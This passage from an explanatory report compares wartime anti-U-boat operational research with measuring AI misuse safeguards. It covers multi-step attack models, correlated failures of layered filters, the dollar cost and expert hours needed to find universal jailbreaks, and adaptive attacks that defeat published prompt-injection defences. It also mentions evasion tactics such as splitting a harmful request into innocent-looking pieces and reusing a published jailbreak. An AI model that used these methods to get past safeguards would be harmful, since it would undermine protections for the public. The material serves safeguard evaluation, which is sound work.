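The Allies also had to decide how large to make their convoys. Blackett had begun with a different question, using statistics to study how well ships and aircraft protected convoys. According to McCue, in a review of the book *Blackett's War*, Blackett compared convoys of different sizes and found that each lost nearly the same number of ships. Larger convoys therefore lost a smaller share of their ships, which contradicted Royal Navy doctrine. Lloyd, in a thesis on the same battles, credits the convoy-size study to two other scientists in Blackett's group. Before making his recommendation, Blackett asked himself what size of convoy he would want his own children to cross the Atlantic in. His report went to the British Cabinet's anti-U-boat committee for its meeting on 5 February 1943, according to MacKay (2023) in *Slide-Rule Strategy*.

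The American analysts' figures for wolf-pack attacks in the North Atlantic in 1941 and 1942 follow the same pattern. The last column is the sinkings divided by the average convoy size.

| Ships in convoy | Pack attacks | Average escorts | Ships sunk per attack | Share of convoy sunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | 1 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 64% |
| 15–24 | 8 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 24% |
| 25–34 | 11 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 19% |
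| 35–44 | 13 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 16% |
| 45–54 | 7 | 6.5 | 4.9 | 9–11% |
| 55 and over | 2 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 14% |

The online transcription of this table gives 78.3 as the average size of convoys in the 45–54 class, which must be an error, so the share for that class appears as a range calculated from the class limits. The top and bottom rows together cover only three attacks. In the other four rows, packs sank about five or six ships per attack whatever the size of the convoy.

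These figures cover only convoys that a pack attacked. If U-boats had attacked large convoys more often, their advantage could have disappeared, so the analysts also checked the frequency of attacks. They followed 114 convoys across the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. Convoys of 10 to 29 ships lost 0.9 ships on average, and convoys of 50 to 69 lost 1.0. Days with sinkings were about equally common for both. A ship in one of the large convoys therefore ran about a third of the risk of a ship in one of the smaller ones. The pattern of similar losses regardless of convoy size did not extend to very small convoys. American submarines sank 0.23 ships for every Japanese ship sailing alone and 1.07 for every convoy of ten.

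The range of the torpedoes explains the table better than the geometrical argument another analyst later supplied. A torpedo with a range of 5,000 yards could cross only three or four columns, so adding more columns did not give it more ships to hit. The geometrical argument is that merchant ships fill the area of a convoy, while escorts guard its edge. A convoy with four times as many ships has only twice the perimeter, so four times as many escorts would guard it twice as densely. This is a good reason to merge small convoys and pool their escorts, but it cannot explain the table, where large convoys had hardly more escorts than small ones.

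Escorts reduced the number of ships each U-boat sank. Packs sank 0.88 ships per U-boat when a convoy had one to four escorts, and 0.34 when it had ten to fifteen. A straight line through the figures reaches zero sinkings at 16 escorts. The analysts doubted that any number of escorts could give complete protection, and suggested that commanders might have been unwilling to attack such a well-defended convoy. Their estimate of the approach step therefore combined the U-boats' ability to attack with their crews' willingness to try.

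The case for large convoys also depended on how U-boats attacked. In September 1940, the Admiralty's anti-submarine staff considered the possibility that a U-boat would stay about 8,000 yards from the centre of a convoy and fire at the whole mass of ships. A larger convoy would then present a denser target. Lloyd and colleagues calculate that a ship in a convoy four times as large, with four times the escorts, would be half as vulnerable to close attack but twice as vulnerable to these long-range salvoes. In their simulation of such an attack on convoy SC 107, which assumed that the escorts would not detect the boats in time, each U-boat sank an average of 1.81 ships, compared with 1.07 in the real battle. The Germans never adopted the tactic, so large convoys remained the right choice.

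### The steps of an AI-assisted attack

The same method works for AI misuse. An attacker has to get access to a model, get requests past its refusal training and filters, and receive an answer that is correct and usable. The attacker also has to avoid a ban for long enough to finish, and then act on the answer. The chance of success is

P(access) × P(pass | access) × P(usable | pass) × P(no ban | usable) × P(act | no ban).

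The vertical bar means "given". Each factor after the first is a conditional probability, the chance of completing a step for attackers who have completed all the earlier ones. The following example uses invented figures for 1,000 would-be attackers.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Attackers remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Get access | 80% | 800 |
| Get past refusals and filters | 10% | 80 |
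| Receive a correct and usable answer | 50% | 40 |
| Avoid a ban until finished | 50% | 20 |
| Act on the answer successfully | 5% | 1 |

The conditions matter because the attackers who reach the later steps are not a random sample. The 80 who get past the filters are probably more skilled and patient than the 720 who fail, and so probably better at avoiding bans. Suppose only 10 per cent of all 800 attackers with access would avoid a ban. Using that figure in place of 50 per cent would leave four attackers at that step instead of 20, making the final estimate five times too low.

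All the factors also have to use the same unit. If a single request has a 10 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts are rarely independent, but a table of attackers still needs a success rate per attacker, not per request. An attacker may also split the work into many requests that each look innocent, so the filter has no reason to block any of them.

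The order of the steps can also matter. If monitoring leads to a ban a day after the attacker receives the last answer they need, the ban may prevent future attacks but does not stop this one.

Publishing a universal jailbreak is like calling in a wolf pack, because other attackers no longer have to search for their own. Suppose this raises the share who get past the filters from 10 to 60 per cent and leaves the other steps unchanged. Six times as many attackers would then succeed. A red-team exercise in which everyone works alone would produce the 10 per cent figure and miss this risk.

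Red teams and graders can supply figures for the filters and the answers, but the last step happens outside the AI system, so experts have to estimate its probability. If they estimate 5 per cent and the true figure is 15, there will be three times as many successful attacks as estimated. A comparison between two safeguards can avoid this problem if attackers who have an answer are equally likely to succeed with it under either safeguard. The unknown probability then cancels out of the ratio between the two, just as the convoy calculation needed only the ratio between convoys and lone ships.

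### Layers that fail together

Multiplying the estimates is riskier when several defences work against the same attackers. Sternhell and Thorndike compared convoys of 90 ships with convoys of 30. The larger convoys would have three times as many escorts and three times as many hours of air cover a day. The analysts multiplied the risk by 0.56 for the size of the convoy, 0.55 for the escorts and 0.30 for the aircraft, and concluded that a ship's risk would fall to about a tenth. But the combined gain would be smaller if aircraft and escorts often stopped the same U-boats, as they may have. The records were of little use for checking this, since the table of pack attacks contains only two on convoys of 55 ships or more.

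The layers around an AI model can overlap in the same way. Suppose each of two filters misses 10 per cent of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss 1 per cent. Now suppose that 200 of every 1,000 attacks are hard to recognise, and that each filter misses half of these and catches all the others. Each still misses 100 attacks, or 10 per cent. But the 100 that get past the first filter are all hard ones, and the second misses half of them:

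P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first misses) = 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

Fifty attacks get through instead of ten because both filters do worse on the hard attacks, even though their mistakes on those attacks are independent of each other. An attacker who learns which kind is hard and uses only that kind will get 25 per cent of attempts through.

Real measurements can come very close to this example. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested layers that check what an AI agent is about to do, such as deleting a database, and block dangerous actions. Of the 560 actions that the layers should have blocked, two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5 per cent. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1 per cent of the time, but this happened 5.2 per cent of the time. When one judge missed an action, the other also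 missed it about half the time.

One judge combined with fixed rules did much better. The rules, which look for patterns in the text of the action, missed 13.4 per cent on their own, but only 1.3 per cent of the actions got past both layers. That is close to the 1.4 per cent expected if the two layers made mistakes independently, though Yang had too few cases to show that they did. But even judges from different companies tended to miss the same actions.

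A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to its value in the stack. Adding rules for cloud computing reduced the rule layer's misses by about a fifth, but caught nothing that a set of three judges had let through. The rules made different mistakes from the judges, but they missed 53 per cent of actions from areas they did not cover. Yang tested the layers on agents' actions, not on requests for dangerous information, and nobody was adapting to the layers. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

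Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, came closer to the misuse problem. They placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small and now old open-weight model, and used automated attacks to seek answers to 100 harmful requests. They adapted the attacks to each safeguard and to the combined system. One safeguard, a classifier for prompts and responses, was so much stronger than the others that the researchers also tested the remaining six without it.

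On its own, the best of those six safeguards let 65 per cent of attacks succeed. Counting only the requests on which all six had failed separately gave a prediction of 47 per cent for the combined system. When the researchers attacked the whole system, 57 per cent succeeded, so combining the safeguards achieved less than half of the expected improvement over the best single one. Multiplying the six success rates would have given about 14 per cent, but this is not a valid prediction because each rate already includes the attacks that the model resists without any added safeguard, and the product counts this resistance six times.

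Much of the overlap came from differences between the requests. Even with no safeguards, repeated attacks tended to succeed on the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62 between runs. No pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. Differences in how easily the model answered each request accounted for 71 per cent of the association between pairs of the six weaker safeguards. Four of the seven safeguards did almost nothing against these attacks, passing on the model's own answer nearly every time, so adding layers like these makes a system look better defended without making it much safer.

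The strong classifier allowed 3 per cent of the first kind of attack to succeed and 19 per cent of the second kind, even though the second had a thirtieth of the search budget. These percentages would not carry over to the much stronger models and filters of late 2026, but the same test would work on them. Developers can measure each layer on the attacks that got past the previous one and then attack the complete system.

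They should also run harmless requests through the complete system, because false positives can combine in unexpected ways too. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on 100 harmless requests. When the safeguards were used separately, at least one led to a refusal for 60 of the requests. The combined system refused those 60 and 23 more. Some of the safeguards changed the model's instructions or its input, and together they caused the additional refusals.

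## Measuring success per unit of effort and opportunity

A count of successes depends on how hard people tried and how many chances they had, as well as on how good their methods were. Between May and October 1942, US Army crews searching off the east coast of the United States made 32 contacts with U-boats by eye alone and seven with radar at night. But the crews without radar flew 21,108 hours, or 660 for each contact, while the crews using radar at night flew 1,125 hours, or 161 for each contact. The crews using radar therefore found U-boats about four times as fast.

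These figures come from *Offensive Search*, a later chapter of Sternhell and Thorndike's report. The likely explanation is that U-boats in the area stayed submerged by day and surfaced at night, so the night crews had more boats to find. In daylight, crews with radar still flew 466 hours per contact. Much of the gain therefore came from searching at night, which radar made possible. To compare methods fairly, analysts have to allow for both effort, such as flying hours, and opportunity, such as the number of U-boats on the surface.

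### Sweep rates in the Bay of Biscay

The sweep rate allows for both. Late in 1942, analysts used it to work out what an air offensive in the Bay of Biscay could achieve. U-boats from the French ports had to cross a band about 300 miles wide within reach of aircraft based in Britain. The analysts treated the patrolled area, A, as a 300-mile square, or 90,000 square miles.

Suppose that r U-boats cross this area in a month and that each spends t hours on the surface. Together they spend r × t hours on the surface. A month has about 720 hours, so the average number of surfaced boats at any moment is rt/720, and the number per square mile is rt/(720A). If the aircraft fly h hours in the month and sweep Q square miles an hour, they sweep Qh square miles in total. Multiplying this area by the number of surfaced boats per square mile gives the expected number of sightings, N:

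N = Q h r t / (720 A).

Doubling either the amount of flying or the number of U-boats should therefore double the number of sightings, even if the aircrews and their equipment are no better.

In the summer of 1942, an average of 71 boats a month crossed the Bay. If each spent 13 hours on the surface, about 1.3 boats were surfaced at any moment across the 90,000 square miles. The analysts expected aircraft with the older metre-wave radar to sweep 800 square miles an hour. At 3,400 flying hours a month, the aircraft would cover the area 30 times and make about 40 sightings. They made 30 sightings a month.

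The formula also gave the size of force the offensive would need. To sight each boat once on average, N has to equal r, so the number of boats cancels out and the flying hours needed are

h = 720 A / (Q t).

With metre-wave radar this came to about 6,000 flying hours a month. The newer centimetre-wave radar, with an expected sweep rate of 2,800 square miles an hour, would need only 1,800 hours. A long-range aircraft could fly about 50 hours a month, so about 40 aircraft with the newer radar would be enough.

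To find the sweep rate that crews achieved in practice, analysts can rearrange the formula:

Q = 720 A N / (h r t).

The last column of this table applies it to each month's records, with t fixed at 13 hours.

| Month | Flying hours | Transits | Sightings | Sightings per 100 transits | Sweep rate (square miles an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1942 | 2,600 | 50 | 26 | 52 | 1,000 |
| July | 3,750 | 65 | 20 | 31 | 410 |
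| August | 3,200 | 80 | 37 | 46 | 720 |
| September | 4,100 | 90 | 39 | 43 | 530 |
| October | 4,100 | 95 | 18 | 19 | 230 |
| November | 4,600 | 140 | 19 | 14 | 150 |
| December | 3,400 | 130 | 14 | 11 | 160 |
| January 1943 | 3,130 | 105 | 10 | 10 | 150 |
| February | 4,400 | 100 | 32 | 32 | 360 |
| March | 4,600 | 135 | 42 | 31 | 340 |
| April | 4,200 | 115 | 52 | 45 | 540 |
| May | 5,350 | 120 | 98 | 81 | 760 |
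| June | 5,900 | 57 | 60 | 105 | 890 |
| July | 8,700 | 78 | 81 | 104 | 590 |

The analysts divided these months into three periods, with breaks after September and January. The aircraft sighted 43 per cent of transits in the first period, 13 per cent in the second and 60 per cent in the third. Combined with the average flying hours for each period, these shares imply sweep rates of about 630, 170 and 540 square miles an hour.

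Raw counts understate how far the sweep rate fell in the second period. Sightings halved, from 122 in the first four months to 61 in the next four, even though the aircraft flew more and many more U-boats crossed the Bay. At the earlier sweep rate, the crews would have made about 220 sightings in the later months.

In June 1943 the count was misleading in the other direction. Sightings fell from 98 in May to 60, but the number of transits halved and the sweep rate rose. In July sightings recovered to 81 and sightings per transit hardly changed, but the aircraft flew nearly 50% more hours, so their sweep rate fell by a third. Dividing sightings by the number of U-boats alone would not have shown this fall.

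Aircraft could sight the same boat more than once, so a figure above 100 sightings per 100 transits does not mean that they saw every boat. If sightings happened at random, an average of 1.04 per transit would leave about 35 per cent of transits with none.

The monthly sweep rates are also less precise than they look. Every transit count before June 1943 is a multiple of five, which suggests that the counts are estimates, and any error in them carries over to the sweep rate. Luck also matters when the numbers are small. Crews who made ten sightings in January could easily have made six or fifteen with the same skill and equipment, so the averages for each period are more reliable than the monthly rates.

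### The U-boats' choice of surfaced hours

A larger problem with t is that the U-boat commanders chose it. The analysts estimated how long a boat would take to cross the 300-mile band for different proportions of time submerged.

| Share of time on the surface | Whole crossing (hours) | Hours on the surface |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, at 10 knots | 30 | 30 |
| 50% | 42 | 21 |
| 20% | 71 | 14 |
| 10% | 125 | 13 |

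A U-boat that dived more moved more slowly, so it could not cut its time on the surface much below 13 hours. Going from 20 to 10 per cent of the time on the surface reduced its exposure by about an hour but made the crossing more than two days longer. The analysts planned around the 13-hour figure so that the offensive would work even against U-boats that dived as much as they could.

But sighting records give only the product of Q and t. Suppose that in the summer of 1942 every boat crossed entirely on the surface, spending 30 hours surfaced, and that in the autumn every boat stayed submerged as much as possible, spending 13. The real sweep rate in the summer would have been about 270 square miles an hour instead of 630. It would have fallen by less than 40 per cent in the autumn, but an analyst who kept t at 13 for both seasons would have calculated a fall of more than 70 per cent. Most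 of the apparent loss of performance would have come from a change in the U-boats' tactics, and better equipment might not have been the right remedy.

The analysts attributed the actual fall mainly to search receivers, which let boats surface fairly safely at night, and partly to winter flying conditions. McCue later adjusted the sweep rates for the time of year and found that the seasons did not fully explain the changes. He judged that the most effective German innovation was a tactic, maximum submergence.

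Records from the Moroccan coast show how much the enemy's caution could matter. The analysts calculated how many contacts American patrols should have made if each aircraft had a sweep width of 5 miles and every U-boat in the area was visible. Within 200 miles of land, the crews made five of the 83 expected contacts. Between 400 and 600 miles out, they made ten of the expected 30. The effective sweep width was therefore 0.3 miles near the coast and 1.6 miles further out. *Offensive Search* suggests that U-boats took fewer precautions far from the air bases. An aircraft could therefore become five times as effective by flying further out with the same crew and radar.

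Comparing two methods at the same time and place can reduce this problem. In the Bay in May 1943, with visibility of 5 to 12 miles, patrols above 2,000 feet made 26 sightings per 100 sorties and lower patrols made 14. In clearer weather the figures were 37 and 22. Both groups were looking for the same U-boats in the same month, so the unknown number of surfaced hours mostly cancels out of the ratio of their sighting rates. The comparison could still mislead if, for example, the aircraft with the best radar usually flew higher.

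### The cost of finding a universal jailbreak

In tests of AI safeguards, attackers search for jailbreaks, whereas in the Bay of Biscay the defenders searched for U-boats. A good safeguard makes the attackers' search slow or expensive. The number of jailbreaks they find depends on how much they try, so it has to be reported with a measure of effort, just as the number of U-boat sightings did.

An attack success rate includes some of this information. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average to get past Astra's refusals and about 2.4 to get past Sol's. The Astra system card also describes a test in which the model passes with a budget of n attempts only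 if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. But neither measure distinguishes an attempt that costs a few cents from one that takes a day of skilled work.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in California, has estimated the cost in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the group collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program chose 1,000 combinations at random as candidate attacks, and an experienced red-teamer designed 500 more.

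The researchers wrote 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they began with eight requests per domain. If an attack worked on at least half of these, they tried it on 24 more, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on the full set. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the full set in at least one domain.

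| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Average cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | over $14,000 |

The red-teamer's 500 attacks included 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but again none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The cost for each of the first two models is the total spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it produced, much like flying hours per contact. This implies total spending of about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures cover running the models but not the work of building FAR.AI's tools. The group's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says the dollar figures measure how hard an attack is to find and are not a market price.

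The average is also not quite what an attacker would pay, since an attacker may need only one jailbreak and has to make sure that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who tries candidates one at a time and stops at the first that works. In simplified form,

cost = c × m × k × d,

where c is the average price of one attempt, m is the average number of attempts spent on each candidate, k is the average number of candidates the attacker goes through, and d is a correction for near-duplicates.

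The attacker tests each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it works on fewer than half. Confirming that a surviving candidate is universal takes 103 attempts, including the first eight. If a share s of the candidates survive the first test, then

m = 8 + s × (103 − 8).

In an invented example, suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, a tenth of the candidates pass the first test, one candidate in 50 is universal, and there is no correction for duplicates. The attacker makes 17.5 attempts per candidate on average and spends about $44. An attacker who ran all 103 attempts on every candidate, instead of dropping those that failed the first test, would spend about $258 to get past the same safeguards.

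Timm and colleagues correct for near-duplicates because they reason that ten versions of one idea are harder to find than ten unrelated ideas. This is questionable, since someone drawing candidates at random is just as likely to pick a working one whether or not the working ones resemble each other. Duplicates matter more after the developer responds, because one repair may stop all ten versions.

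The result depends heavily on the method. For cybersecurity requests to Grok 4.5, the simple average was $24, while the estimate was $206 for an attacker who screens candidates first and $954 for one who doesn't. The model and safeguards were the same in all three cases. As in the Bay, part of the measured performance depends on what the attacker chooses to do.

The ranking of the models changed much less than the prices. When Timm and colleagues varied the size of the first test, the threshold for a universal jailbreak and several other settings, Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to jailbreak, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the other two cost far more. Like the patrols at different heights, the models were compared under nearly the same conditions. They all faced the same attacks, so errors in the assumptions about the attacker affect all four in a similar way.

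The gap did not extend to biology, where the random attacks included no universal jailbreak on any of the four models. The overall prices for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from their weaknesses in the other four domains.

### What zero in 1,000 means

A model may still have universal jailbreaks even if 1,000 random attacks find none. If a share p of all possible combinations are universal jailbreaks, the chance that 1,000 random draws miss them all is (1 − p)^1000. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.3 per cent, so finding none gives 95 per cent confidence that the true share is below roughly 0.3 per cent. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is about three divided by the number of tries.

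In a pool of 100 million combinations, a share of 0.3 per cent would still be 300,000 jailbreaks. If the true share were that high, an attacker who tried 100 random combinations would have about a 26 per cent chance of finding at least one.

The figure of more than $14,000 comes from the same rule. It is roughly what the whole search would cost divided by three, so it depends on how long the testers looked. If they had spent ten times as much and still found nothing, the figure would have been ten times as high with the same safeguards. It is a lower limit on the average cost of this kind of search, and a lucky attacker could pay much less.

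Grading errors also affect the result. Three automated graders judged whether each answer gave real help. When Timm and colleagues checked them against human judgements of 600 answers, the graders had missed 23.6 per cent of the successful jailbreaks. If they missed that share everywhere, an attack that worked on 90 per cent of requests would score only about 69 per cent and fall short of the threshold. The human-checked sample from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models contained no successful jailbreaks, so the researchers could not measure the graders' miss rate for those models.

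Above all, the limit of 0.3 per cent applies only to attackers who combine these building blocks at random. None of the red-teamer's 500 attacks succeeded, which gives a weaker limit of 0.6 per cent, and only if the red-teamer's choices are typical of what experts would try. Timm and colleagues also left out adaptive attacks, which they note need more resources but can work better against the strongest defences.

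### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute measures effort in hours instead of dollars. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first system, using a weakness that was already public. The second system required a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours to find, about 40 times as much effort. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

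The time needed to jailbreak a model varied as much between kinds of harm as between systems. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) reported that one model took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Some companies' newest models took about half an hour and others about five hours. A single figure for a company, or even a model, can therefore hide a thirtyfold difference between kinds of harm.

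Davies called time to a jailbreak a "pretty rough metric", and a simple calculation supports him. If an expert had the same chance of success in every hour of work, a single successful seven-hour search would be consistent with a true average time of anywhere from about two hours to about 275. Repeating the search with several independent experts would narrow this range considerably.

In later cybersecurity tests, the institute's staff took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on all the malicious cybersecurity requests that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the institute then found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing on the next family of models, often within hours. Some of these jailbreaks let the model carry out long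 tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them.

FAR.AI's random and expert-designed attacks had found nothing against either GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sets of results are compatible because the attackers were very different. FAR.AI's test was static, while the institute's experts could adapt. On GPT-5.6, they could also see the exact wording of OpenAI's rules, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and the filters' verdicts as they arrived. Real attackers would not see any of this. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI had also worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, and FAR.AI tested the released model. The institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

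The difference shows that a price means little without a description of the attacker. At an assumed $200 an hour, ten hours of expert work would cost $2,000, about a seventh of FAR.AI's lower limit of $14,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A security team that took that limit as the least any attacker would have to pay could badly underestimate a skilled one.

### Changes in price, skill and automation

The dollar cost of a jailbreak can change even when the safeguards have not. FAR.AI calculated the cost of each attempt from the developer's prices and the amount of text the model processed. If the developer of Grok 4.5 halved its prices, the cost of finding a universal jailbreak would fall from $58 to $29, although an attacker would need just as many attempts. Doubling its prices would likewise make its safeguards appear twice as strong. Publishing the number of attempts alongside the cost would make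 such changes easy to spot.

Measuring effort in hours has the same weakness when attackers' skill changes. The ten-minute result measured the time needed to look up and apply an attack that somebody else had already found. Most would-be attackers are not experts. The UK AI Security Institute expects a novice to take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, but it cannot tell from tests with experts how much longer.

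Testers also get better with practice. Davies observed that whenever defenders made progress, his team developed more sophisticated attacks. If a safeguard becomes twice as hard to beat while the testers become twice as good, beating it still takes the same number of hours, and the safeguard's improvement goes unnoticed.

Automation can make expert hours a poor measure of effort. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With tools like this, an expert might spend an hour setting up a search and leave computers to do the rest, so a fall from seven expert hours to one could mean weaker safeguards or just better tools. Computing effort therefore matters too. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The best one succeeded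 on 10 per cent of a set of cybersecurity tasks at first, and on none after OpenAI had strengthened the safeguards. This is useful evidence about that attack, but calculating the average processor time per jailbreak would also require the number of jailbreaks found.

Testers could separate some of these effects by keeping a frozen copy of an older system, with all its safeguards, and attacking it again alongside the new one. Suppose experts needed four hours to beat the old system last year, and a new group now needs one hour for the frozen copy and four for the new system. For today's experts with today's tools, the new system takes four times as long to beat as the old one. Testers would miss this improvement if they compared only the times for each year's newest system, which were four hours in both years. The new group should not include anyone who has attacked the old system before,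 because people who remember its weaknesses would make it look too easy.

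## Testing with attackers who respond to the defence

The effort needed to beat a safeguard depends on who is attacking it. Anyone testing a safeguard has to decide what the attackers know about it, what they see after each attempt, how skilled they are and when they stop. The Royal Navy faced similar choices in January 1942, when it set up the Western Approaches Tactical Unit in Liverpool to study U-boat attacks and train the officers who escorted convoys.

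### Playing the U-boat commander

Gilbert Roberts ran the unit with a team of Wrens, members of the Women's Royal Naval Service. As Parkin (2020) describes in *The Wargame That Revealed a Nazi U-Boat Tactic*, they used the floor as a board, and one team commanding the escorts took turns with another commanding the U-boats. In an early game Roberts replayed a recent battle around convoy HG 76, moving 48 model ships in two-minute steps. A U-boat had sunk a ship in the middle of the convoy, which was hard to explain if U-boats fired from outside it, as most officers believed. Roberts concluded that the boat had come up from behind on the surface, fired from between the columns of ships and then dived to let the convoy pass overhead. He and two Wrens then tested responses and devised a manoeuvre called Raspberry, in which escorts all around the convoy searched for the hidden boat.

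This story comes largely from memoirs that Roberts wrote some twenty years after the war. Carlson (2025), in *Western Approaches Tactical Unit*, compared the memoirs with official records and German sources and found many errors. By Carlson's account, Roberts was wrong about which torpedo the U-boats used, where they fired from and whether they dived afterwards. However, Lloyd and colleagues describe leading U-boat commanders who attacked from inside convoys, and some who let the convoy pass and left from its rear. Roberts may have mistaken the habits of a few commanders for those of the whole force.

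A player in a game can use only the tactics that the designers think of or allow. If the Wrens always attacked from between the columns, a manoeuvre that caught them there would win every game, even if most real U-boats attacked from somewhere else. The mistake probably did limited harm. Carlson found that the published version of Raspberry bore no resemblance to Roberts's theory and was essentially a modified form of Buttercup, a manoeuvre that the anti-submarine specialist Frederic Walker had already established with his escort group.

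The scoring of the games was also open to doubt. According to a well-known story, Admiral Max Horton, a former submariner, played the U-boat against a young Wren, Janet Okell, and lost five times in a row. Horton's biographer told the story differently, and Carlson believes that Roberts, the umpire, skewed the results. Roberts had also helped to design the tactic being tested, so Okell's five wins are poor evidence that it worked.

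Carlson rates the unit much more highly as a school. About 5,000 officers took its one-week course, and most escort commanders had no formal education in anti-submarine warfare. The games taught officers to expect an enemy who would react, and could do so without copying German tactics exactly, though an exact copy was needed to estimate how often a manoeuvre would work at sea.

A test opponent can also be more capable than the real enemy. Lloyd and colleagues describe an Admiralty paper on how U-boats could do more damage. It proposed putting a commander at the scene and sending the whole pack through the escort screen at one point, from ahead of the convoy. The paper changed the attackers' tactics but kept the defenders' fixed, although the Allies could have responded by moving most of their escorts to the front.

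### Trials and operations

The Allies also ran trials with copies of German equipment. In the last year of the war, they needed to know how well radar could find a Schnorchel, the breathing tube of a submerged U-boat. *Employment of Search Radar in Relations to Enemy Countermeasures*, another chapter of Sternhell and Thorndike's report, gives typical results from trials in which aircraft looked for dummy Schnorchels.

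| Result | AN/APS-15 radar | ASG radar |
|---|---|---|
| Average range on a surfaced submarine | 32 miles | 19 miles |
| Average range on a Schnorchel | 10.5 miles | 4.1 miles |
| Runs that made contact, calmer seas | 82% | 67% |
| Runs that made contact, rougher seas | 55% | 32% |

Multiplying the fraction of the range that remained by the share of runs that made contact gives a rough estimate of the remaining sweep rate. The better radar in calmer seas kept 10.5/32 × 0.82, or 27 per cent, of its sweep rate. The other radar in rougher seas kept 4.1/19 × 0.32, or 7 per cent. These figures assume that the aircraft would never miss a surfaced boat. The analysts put the loss at between 75 and 95 per cent.

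They then compared this with operations near the British Isles from November 1944 to March 1945. The area contained about 0.25 U-boats per 1,000 square miles, and the analysts assumed that each used its Schnorchel a quarter of the time. On average there was therefore one exposed Schnorchel per 16,000 square miles. In 19,360 hours of flying, crews made 16 contacts at night, so the sweep rate Q follows from

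16 = 19,360 × Q / 16,000,

which gives about 13 square miles an hour. This corresponds to a sweep width of about a tenth of a mile, or 1 per cent of the width for a surfaced U-boat. Radar had kept between 5 and 25 per cent of its effectiveness in the trials, so they had overestimated its performance against real Schnorchels by a factor of between 5 and 25.

One reason is that the trial crews knew roughly where the Schnorchel was. Crews on operations flew 1,210 hours for each contact, and an operator who had watched an empty screen for weeks may have been more likely to miss a faint echo.

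The operational estimate depends on the assumption that U-boats used their Schnorchels for a quarter of the time. If they had used them for only 5 per cent of the time, the calculated loss would have been 95 per cent, the same as the worst trial result. But 5 per cent is little more than an hour a day, probably too little to keep the batteries charged. Some of the 16 contacts were radar echoes that disappeared, and if any of these were not U-boats, radar did even worse than the analysts calculated.

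Trials can also make the enemy's equipment look better than it is in use. When the Allies tested captured examples of Tunis, a late German search receiver, it detected an aircraft's radar from about 15 miles away when the aircraft was at 100 feet, and from 40 miles or more when it was above 1,000 feet. According to the chapter, the range in real use was undoubtedly somewhat shorter. German crews had distrusted earlier search receivers and used them inconsistently, and a careful test of a captured set cannot reproduce that behaviour.

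AI safeguard tests can also overstate a filter's strength if developers have already trained it on the attacks in the test, which gives it an advantage like that of the radar crews who knew where to look. Tests can understate a filter's strength if testers can see its internal verdicts, as the UK AI Security Institute's staff could with GPT-5.6, because ordinary users lack that help.

### Twelve defences under adapted attack

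In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues measured how much tests with fixed attacks can overstate a defence's strength. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For each defence, the team chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work and adapted it to that defence. Against most of the defences, the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

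Only two of the 12 concerned jailbreaks. The adapted attacks succeeded 98 per cent of the time against one and 100 per cent against the other. The other ten concerned prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent act against its user. Prompt injection harms different people from the misuse in this report, but testers have the same problem in both cases of choosing which attacker to test against.

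The results for two models show what the fixed attack missed. The fixed attack used a single standard template, while the adaptive search could make up to 800 queries in each scenario.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adapted | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
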